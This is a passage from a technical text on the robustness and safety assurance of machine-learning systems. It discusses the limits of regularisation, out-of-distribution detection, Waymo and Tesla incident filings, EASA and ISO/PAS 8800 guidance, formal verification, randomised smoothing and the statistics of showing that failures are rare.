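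Weight penalties do not prevent a model from being highly confident about inputs unlike its training data. In a linear model with two classes, an input with a score of 1 gets a confidence of 73%. An input ten times as far from the decision boundary gets 99.995%, whether or not it resembles anything in the training data. A penalty that halves the weights also halves the scores, but an input twenty times as far away still gets 99.995%. The training data contains no examples of unknown classes, so the loss does not penalise a model for being certain about them.

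Some regularisation can still help a model detect unfamiliar inputs. Mitros and Mac Namee (2021), in *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection*, trained a small network on three clusters of artificial points and then added points from four unfamiliar clusters. They measured how often a familiar point got a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, where 50% is no better than chance. The plain network scored 61.6%, although it classified every familiar point correctly. Adding dropout, keeping it on during use and averaging several predictions raised the score to 75.1%. Regularisation also helped overall in their tests on real images, but they warn that stronger regularisation may make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

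### Gains on one test, losses on another

Spratling measured such trade-offs by testing the same networks on five types of data: clean images, corrupted images, adversarially altered images, objects from unknown classes, and unrecognisable images such as random blobs or scrambled pixels. Each network rejected an image if its confidence was below a threshold. Spratling set that threshold so that the network accepted 99% of the clean images it classified correctly, and used it in all five tests.

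The table shows the percentage of images that networks trained on CIFAR-10 handled correctly. For an image from a known class, the network is correct if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. It must reject any image that is unrecognisable or from an unknown class. RegMixup is a version of mixup designed for corrupted images and unknown classes.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked | Unknown classes | Unrecognisable |
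|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.7% | 78.9% | 1.2% | 39.0% | 26.6% |
| Random noise | 89.5% | 84.1% | 23.2% | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 77.8% | 58.3% | 17.4% | 2.2% |
| PixMix | 94.4% | 89.0% | 2.1% | 73.3% | 97.2% |
| RegMixup | 95.0% | 84.2% | 1.9% | 32.9% | 67.6% |

Adversarial training was by far the best defence against attack, but it more than halved the share of unknown objects that the network rejected. The network also accepted almost all of the unrecognisable images. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes a network less confident about ordinary images. The confidence threshold must then be lower to accept 99% of them, which also lets more unfamiliar images through.

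PixMix had the best results on three of the five tests but almost no resistance to attack. Random noise improved results on corrupted images but roughly halved the rejection of unknown classes. A developer who tested only clean and corrupted images would have concluded that noise improves robustness while lowering ordinary accuracy somewhat, and would have missed the loss on unknown classes.

The size of these effects depends on the threshold and the dataset. When Spratling set the threshold to accept only 95% of correctly classified clean images, adversarially trained models rejected 49.8% of unknown objects, compared with 74.6% for plain training. On CIFAR-100, with the threshold set to accept 99%, RegMixup handled only 6.8% of unrecognisable images correctly, compared with 19.5% for plain training.

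Spratling also tested leading models from RobustBench. With the 95% setting, one adversarially trained model handled 84.9% of attacked images correctly but only 22.2% of unrecognisable ones. Another implementation of the same attack reduced the 84.9% to 26.1%, so even the model's best result was uncertain.

These tests were run in 2023 on small images, and larger models trained on more varied data may do better. An average over five types of data is also a poor guide to performance in a particular application, since few cameras will record images with scrambled pixels. The trade-offs still matter for development, because a method chosen to fix one failure can make another worse without affecting the score the developer monitors.

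### Rare combinations of familiar conditions

Training data may include many examples of rain and many of fast roads, but few of deep water on a fast road. The combination may require a different response from either condition alone. A driver can go through a shallow puddle on a slow street and drive fast on a dry main road, but has to stop when the main road is flooded.

A penalty can suppress exactly this kind of knowledge. Suppose a linear model has one weight for standing water, one for a fast road and one for the two together. If the other weights are already right and the loss is half the squared error, the L2 penalty leaves the last weight at a fraction

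$$\frac{q}{q+\lambda}$$

of its correct value, where $q$ is the share of examples with both conditions. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, a condition that occurs in 10% of the examples keeps 99.9% of its effect. A combination that occurs once in 100,000 examples keeps 9%. If it never occurs, the weight is zero and the model simply adds the effects of the two separate conditions.

Deep networks do not have a separate weight for each combination, so the calculation is only a guide. But they show the same kind of failure, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with waterbirds on land.

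*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes an incident on 20 April 2026 in which an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, and its training method is not public, so the case shows that a failure remained in a deployed system but does not show that regularisation was at fault. It also shows that a system can detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. While it worked on a final remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These interim measures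 did not change how the cars respond to water.

### Drift and changed equipment

A trained model does not adjust to changes in its surroundings. Suppose a hospital's model flags patients whose blood lactate is above 2.0 millimoles per litre, and the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads 10% too high. The model will now also flag every patient with a true value between about 1.8 and 2.0. Every reading is too high, so the error does not average out as random measurement noise would.

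Gradual drift is harder to notice than a sudden shift. If a model's accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 0.2 points a month, a weekly check of 500 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The decline would take more than a year to reach twice that size. No penalty in the original training can prevent the decline, because the change happens after training and the developer may not know its direction.

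Moving a model to another hospital can have a much larger effect. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a penalised logistic regression, so its training included regularisation. Its developer had reported that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis would get a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, the figure was 63%.

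At the alert threshold in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. A hospital that relied on the developer's published figures would have expected better performance. The comparison does not isolate a single cause for the gap, because the two evaluations may have differed in their definition of sepsis as well as in their patients and hospital routines.

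### School buses and a software change

A change inside a system can also shift the inputs to one of its components. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that change, features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles could treat a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the way and make it move off. The features had caused no such problem before the release. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus before its stop arm had retracted.

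The recall covered 3,067 systems. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and it installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses, five of them after Waymo's 5 November letter about software updates. Some of those five could have involved cars still waiting for the correction. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials pointed to at least three illegal passes after the installation was complete, so the stated cause may not explain every case.

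Waymo's chief safety officer responded that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving and does not measure how the cars behave around school buses, where children may step into the road because they expect traffic to stop.

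### Errors that share a cause

The training loss usually treats each input separately, but an accident often depends on several errors in a row. Suppose a detector processes 30 frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. Over 1,000 encounters of one second each, it misses the pedestrian in 300 frames. The average loss can be the same whether these misses are scattered or concentrated in ten encounters. If they are scattered, the car loses sight of a pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second at a time and can rely on the frames before and after. If they are concentrated, the detector misses ten pedestrians for the whole second, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres.

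Regularisation may make errors more persistent. Many methods encourage a model to give similar answers to similar inputs. Consecutive frames are very similar, so this stability tends to carry wrong answers as well as right ones from one frame to the next.

The same applies across a fleet, because every car runs the same software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another filing by Waymo, describes failures at freeway construction zones:

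- On 11 and 19 April 2026, in six separate events in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones.
- Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognise and respond to closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo again restricted freeway driving and later recalled 3,871 systems. According to Waymo, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A single weakness in the software could have caused all seven events of 18 May, so counting them as independent mistakes would be misleading. The measures taken after the Phoenix events had not removed this weakness. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

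### Crashes in poor visibility

A lasting loss of visibility can impair a system's ability to detect obstacles and to recognise that something is wrong. This is the subject of a US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that requires human supervision. The system relies only on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

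NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By 18 March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

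Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency believes that other crashes may have gone unreported, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented Tesla from identifying them consistently.

These findings led NHTSA to upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, which it estimates covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The defect remains an allegation, and Tesla's training method is not public, so it is unclear from the crashes whether a different form of regularisation would have helped. But the crashes show why a warning based on the system's own view of the road can fail at the same time as the driving software, since both depend on the same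 cameras.

The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise at all. It also asks for records of tests in poor visibility from before and after the move to cameras alone, and for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

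## Testing and verification within stated operating conditions

NHTSA's questions to Tesla are about what the finished system can detect in fog, smoke and glare, and they would matter just as much if Tesla had trained it differently. Regularisation is a design measure that developers use because it is likely to produce a better model. An assurance argument also needs evidence about the particular model that training produced.

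The same training procedure can produce both good and bad models, as it did when D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model with different random seeds. The University of York's assurance guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, therefore calls for evidence that the model itself meets its safety requirements in every defined operating scenario. This evidence can come from tests or analysis of the model, and test data must be separate from the data used for learning.

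Engineers judge tests of conventional aircraft software by how much of the code the tests run, but this measure does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Developers instead have to measure how well their tests cover the operating conditions.

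### Regularisation in European aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA discusses regularisation under objective LM-07-SL, which says that the applicant should account for the trade-off between bias and variance and show that training is reproducible. EASA calls regularisation a typical way to avoid overfitting in complex models, but says it may be unnecessary when there are far more data than parameters.

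Other objectives cover performance on new data and under changed conditions:

| Objective | What the applicant has to provide |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | Numerical bounds on the gap between error in development and error in operation |
| LM-11 | An analysis of how much the trained model depends on details such as the random starting weights or errors in the training labels |
| LM-12 | Verification that the model stays stable under input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD |
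| LM-13 | Verification of robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog |
| LM-14 | A check of the LM-04 bounds on test data |

An applicant with a perfectly tuned regularisation penalty would still have to meet all five requirements. Under LM-13, EASA also expects tests with adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the training distribution.

Stability and accuracy need separate evidence. A draft ISO/IEC standard on the robustness of neural networks defines stability as the ability to keep the output the same under specified changes to the input. By that definition, a detector that never reports a stop sign is stable, even though it misses every stop sign it is shown.

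Test results can also feed back into training. EASA suggests that an applicant could search for adversarial inputs, add them to the training data and retrain the model. But the earlier test results apply to the old model, and the added inputs can no longer serve as independent tests of the new one. EASA warns that an applicant who returns to the data or training after a failed test may need a new test set.

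### Bounds on the generalisation gap

To meet LM-04, an applicant could turn to statistical learning theory. One bound in EASA's paper uses the VC dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. With $n$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between training error and expected error in operation is below

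$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a network with a VC dimension of one million and ten million training examples, the bound is about 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3.5 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

A developer cannot simply cite small weights as evidence of a small generalisation gap. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warned in the 2024 *MLEAP Final Report*, a study that EASA commissioned, that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation.

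A large test set gives a much tighter bound. If a fixed model makes errors on a share $\hat e$ of $n$ independent test examples, its true error rate is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, however large the network is. This holds only if the developer did not use the test examples to train or choose the model, and if the examples come from the operating distribution. Careful data management can ensure the first condition, but distribution shift violates the second. A margin of 1.2 points is also far too wide for failures that must be very rare.

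### European aviation rules in preparation

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components below the two highest aviation assurance levels, A and B, which cover components whose failure would have the most serious consequences. The models must also be trained before use, with labelled data.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. For example, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its submission to the FAA described the training data and process, and separately gave test results for the trained model. The FAA and Collins agreed on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

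Europe is turning its guidance into formal rules in stages. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, whereas the concept paper offers guidance on particular applications. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications would apply to all aviation sectors, with requirements that depend on the system's authority and its effect on safety. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments and planned a second proposal to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

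EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent during operation.

Developers still have to work out how to meet the objectives, because EASA does not specify the tools or processes to use (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). Industry bodies are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill part of this gap. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists the document as a draft in early October, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

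### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has its own specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies it to a camera-based road sign detector. The example covers one round of development and only some of the specification's requirements.

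The safety analysis starts with the number of stop signs that a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Taking into account the car's speed, its braking and the number of camera frames per sign, it then sets requirements for the detector:

- It must detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
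- It must rarely report a stop sign that does not exist, because unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

The limit on false detections is 99% per frame, but this could mean either the share of frames or the detector's confidence score.

Hawkins translates these requirements into a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90. To calculate this score, a tester ranks the detections by confidence and goes down the list. At each point, recall is the share of real signs found so far, and precision is the share of detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by enough. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes tested. The detector must reach 0.90 across these conditions:

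| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

The developers have about 52,000 images of German roads, with 43 classes of sign, and set aside 20% of each class for internal tests. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They start from a network they previously used in an autonomous truck and train many candidates with mixup, which blends pairs of images to help the model generalise. They choose the candidate with the best balance between missed signs and false detections from those that meet the requirements on the internal test data.

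The chosen model is then tested on new verification data, created by people who took no part in development. This matters because the top internal score among many candidates will be partly due to luck. If the scores of 100 equally good models had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the top score would typically be about 2.5 points too high.

The verification data include extra images at the extremes of each range, as well as combinations that experts consider hard, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. The developers use DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification, to find the point at which the model fails. The model's mAP stays at 0.90 or above up to 0.5 on a haze scale.

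The developers record mixup in the development log, where they justify their choices and note the improvements seen during training. But the evidence that the model meets the requirement comes from the verification results, and the same results would support the same conclusion for a model trained without mixup.

### From frames to missed signs

The score of 0.90 does not by itself guarantee detection in 95% of frames. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, never finds the other 10% and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90. It misses twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows if the missed signs are within 80 metres, but it may be acceptable if they are all further away. Hawkins says that developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, which would include considering how far away the missed signs are.

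The requirement for 95% of frames does not determine how many signs the car misses either. As with the pedestrian detector considered earlier, misses scattered across frames do little harm, but a detector could also meet the requirement while missing one sign in twenty for the whole approach. To show that the car meets the original limit on missed signs per 1,000 miles, developers need results for complete approaches as well as single frames.

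### Counting combinations of conditions

The list of conditions is short, but its levels combine in

$$4\times4\times4\times3\times3\times3 = 1{,}728$$

ways. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 combinations. The 52,000 images could not cover them all even if every image showed a different one. For stop signs alone, an equal division between classes gives about 1,200 images, or about 970 after removing those for internal tests.

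Not every combination is possible. Strong sun glare is unlikely in dense fog, and the data requirement in the example covers only "viable" combinations. Even if only half were viable, there would be fewer than two images for each, which is too few to estimate reliably how often a detector fails.

Developers could settle for covering every pair of condition levels, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign. There are only 183 pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. This would be a reasonable minimum, but it might miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. There are 847 possible combinations of three levels.

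Each new condition multiplies the total, so adding four levels of dirt on the lens would raise it from 1,728 to 6,912. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in the ODD. It suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Ten parameters with ten intervals each would produce ten billion boxes.

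A developer therefore needs a reason to believe that performance in one box is evidence of performance in neighbouring boxes. This belief may be justified when the boxes differ in a smoothly varying quantity such as haze, but it may not be when they differ in the type of sign. Galibert and colleagues tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and found that all of them remained "fuzzy" and needed expert analysis.

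### Conditions missing from the stop-sign tests

Testing all 1,728 combinations would still leave out conditions that a car in Britain may encounter. The list, which Hawkins describes as simplified, does not include snow, dirt on the lens, motion blur or a sign that has turned away from the road. It also has no separate level for unfamiliar objects that look like stop signs, although Hawkins names trees and advertising boards as possible causes of false detections.

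The training images come from Germany, but the car is intended for use in Britain. The developers remove signs that do not occur on British roads, but the data may still lack some British signs. The backgrounds are still German streets, with traffic and most signs on the opposite side of the road. The images were also taken with a different camera from the car's, although the two have the same resolution and comparable performance. Tests on British roads with the car's own camera would show whether these differences matter.

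The haze result is hard to translate into real weather because a uniform haze level corresponds to different fog densities at different distances. Suppose that 0.5 on the scale means that an object keeps half of its contrast. In the fog model from the discussion of augmentation, a sign 80 metres away loses half of its contrast when visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is about 350 metres. A sign 20 metres away loses half only when visibility falls to about 90 metres. The developers would therefore need measurements in real fog to set a limit in metres of visibility.

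Hawkins states that the detector should be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The reported test compares the detector with the threshold of 0.90. To compare it with drivers, developers would have to measure how well drivers do in the same conditions.

Despite these gaps, the developers can use the haze test to identify conditions in which the model fails. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to report any part of the input space in which the model does not meet its requirements. If the model fails in dense fog, they can improve it or, as Hawkins suggests, allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. They could not have set that limit just from knowing that they used mixup.

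### How formal verification works

A test checks individual inputs. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a region. Let $z_k(x)$ be a classifier's score for class $k$. For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a radius $r$, the statement might be

$$z_y(x') > z_k(x') \quad\text{for every } k\neq y \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le r.$$

A fast method of verification calculates the range of each signal in the network, layer by layer. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and the score

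$$s = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

where a positive score means "stop sign". The original input is $(1, 0.5)$, and each number may change by up to 0.1. Both ReLU signals then lie between 0.3 and 0.7. From these ranges alone, the score could be as low as $2\times0.3-0.7=-0.1$, so the method cannot prove that the answer stays the same.

The range method is too pessimistic here because it treats the two signals as independent. Both are positive in this region, so the score is exactly $x_1-3x_2+1$. Its lowest value is 0.1, at $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.6$, which proves the answer cannot change.

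In a larger network, many signals can be positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. An exact verifier has to consider both cases for each of these signals, so $k$ uncertain signals can give $2^k$ combinations. Good tools rule out most combinations without examining them, but computing time can still rise steeply with the size of the network and the region. Faster tools use approximate ranges and may be unable to decide whether an input is safe. For example, attacks might flip the answer for 20% of test images while a verifier proves another 60% safe. The true robust accuracy would then be between 60% and 80%.

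Regularisation can make a model easier to verify. Adversarial training or a penalty on the slope can make the model respond less sharply to its input, which narrows its signal ranges and can increase the share of images for which a verifier finds a proof. The proof applies to the finished model rather than to the training method.

### From aircraft encounters to images

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes an early success with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. A tool called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early neural networks for the system. Each network had 300 ReLU signals and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One property was that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

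This kind of proof covers a whole range of encounters because the conditions translate directly into input ranges. The networks were also trained to reproduce a complete set of tables that gives the right advice for each listed encounter. No comparable formula or table defines every image that contains a stop sign.

For images, verifiers usually check small changes to a given picture. They can also check a change described by a simple formula, such as adding haze at every strength from 0 to 0.5. This is more informative than testing at steps of 0.1, which would miss a failure that occurs only between 0.22 and 0.24. But the proof holds only for that picture and that model of haze.

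Verifiers can now handle far more than 300 signals. The 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, included an image network with 138 million parameters. Some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change, so network size alone is a poor measure of how useful the proofs are. In its 2024 paper, EASA called formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions, but said they appeared limited to "local evaluations".

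### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's internal signals. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the version that became standard. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$, which returns the class that $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

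Suppose $f$ returns "stop sign" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image, where $p$ is more than one half. An attacker who moves the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small move can change only some of the answers. Cohen and colleagues showed that the share of "stop sign" answers cannot fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

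where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is 0.58, so no change of smaller total size can alter the output of $g$, regardless of the internal structure of the network $f$.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the developer estimates a lower limit from random samples. A typical certificate uses 100,000 noisy copies and has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. At 1,000 copies a second, each image takes 100 seconds. A developer can compute certificates offline for test images, but the deployed system also has to use $g$ rather than $f$. With 100 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames a second, the network would have to process 3,000 images a second.

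The method works for much larger networks than exact verification does because it needs only the network's outputs. It loses some accuracy because the network must recognise very noisy images, so developers usually train the network with the same noise, which is a form of data augmentation. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also obscures more of the image.

The certified changes are small. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a radius of 0.58 allows every value to change by about 2.7 levels on a scale of 255. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a change of less than half a level. By comparison, the fog considered earlier raised the brightness of an object 10 metres away by 36 levels.

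### Certificates and new kinds of input

A certificate around a test image covers only inputs near that image. Two unrelated 32 by 32 colour images are typically about 20 apart in straight-line distance if their pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a ball of radius 0.58 around one does not come close to the other. Even with 10,000 certified test images, an image of a different kind, such as a stop sign in a road worker's hand, can lie outside all the balls.

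A developer could certify a new image once it appeared, but the certificate would show only that the classifier's label is stable. If a classifier labels a horse as a car, a verifier may be able to prove that it gives the same wrong label to every image within the radius. Only a correct reference label or a human judgement can show that the classifier is right.

Defenders of certification can reply that no testing covers unknown inputs, and that a proof at least removes doubt about a stated set of input changes. This is an advantage where that set matches a hazard, as with the range of encounters in ACAS Xu or a measured limit on sensor noise. The certificate can then support an assurance argument for that hazard, but fog, new objects and everything else outside the set require other evidence.

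### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures against attacks, including manipulated training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical thresholds and prescribes no training method, so using regularisation does not by itself establish compliance.

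Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start applying in August 2026 and August 2027 (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products under EU sectoral legislation.

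Article 15 applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the Act leaves their requirements to sector-specific legislation. For aviation, EASA drafted the specifications in its November 2025 notice in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

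## Showing that dangerous failures are rare

A safety requirement may allow only one dangerous failure in millions of miles or hours, a rate far too low for an ordinary test set to confirm. A formula gives the minimum number of trials needed to show this, but it assumes that the trials are independent and match future use, and that the model stays the same.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. It then completes $n$ trials without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, the test must be long enough that a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

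$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 error in 100 frames | 300 frames |
| 1 death in 100 million miles | 300 million miles |
| 1 failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

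If one failure occurs during the test, the required number of trials rises to about $4.7/p$. A system that meets the limit can also fail the test. One whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing $3/p$ trials without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second does not satisfy the first row, even though it contains 300 frames, because the frames show nearly the same scene and so are far from independent.

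### How many miles of driving

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. With human drivers, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

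Real cars will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two other goals. Driving the miles in the last row of the table would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
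| Estimate a rate similar to the human rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are even harder to detect. It would take 215 billion miles of driving to show that self-driving cars cause 5% fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety through test driving before release, although they may be able to drive enough miles to compare crash rates.

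Even these figures are optimistic because they depend on the human rate being known and fixed. But that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators generally want any single catastrophic failure condition in a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing for that rate over 3 billion failure-free hours would take 1,000 aircraft, flying around the clock, about 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish a failure rate this low for software.

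Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. They considered an assessor who starts with no strong view about a system's failure rate and then observes $t$ hours without a failure. Under a standard way of representing this ignorance, the probability of a further $s$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing another 10,000 without a failure is 50%, and the chance of a failure during the next ten-hour flight is about 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar systems, but concluded that it could not support claims of failure rates close to one in a billion hours.

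Engineers can sometimes justify claiming such low failure rates for hardware by combining the measured rates of separate parts. This does not work for software, because every copy has the same faults.

### Frames that fail together

The stop-sign detector tested under ISO/PAS 8800 may miss 5% of frames. If a car records ten frames as it approaches a sign, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is

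$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. Now suppose that for 1 sign in 1,000, some condition, such as low sun behind the sign, defeats the detector in every frame. The detector then misses at least 1 sign in 1,000, about ten billion times as many as the first calculation suggests.

A test that counts single frames would hardly reveal the problem. Let $c$ be the share of signs with the shared condition, and $m$ the miss rate per frame for all other signs. The probability of missing a sign completely is

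$$c + (1-c)\,m^{10}.$$

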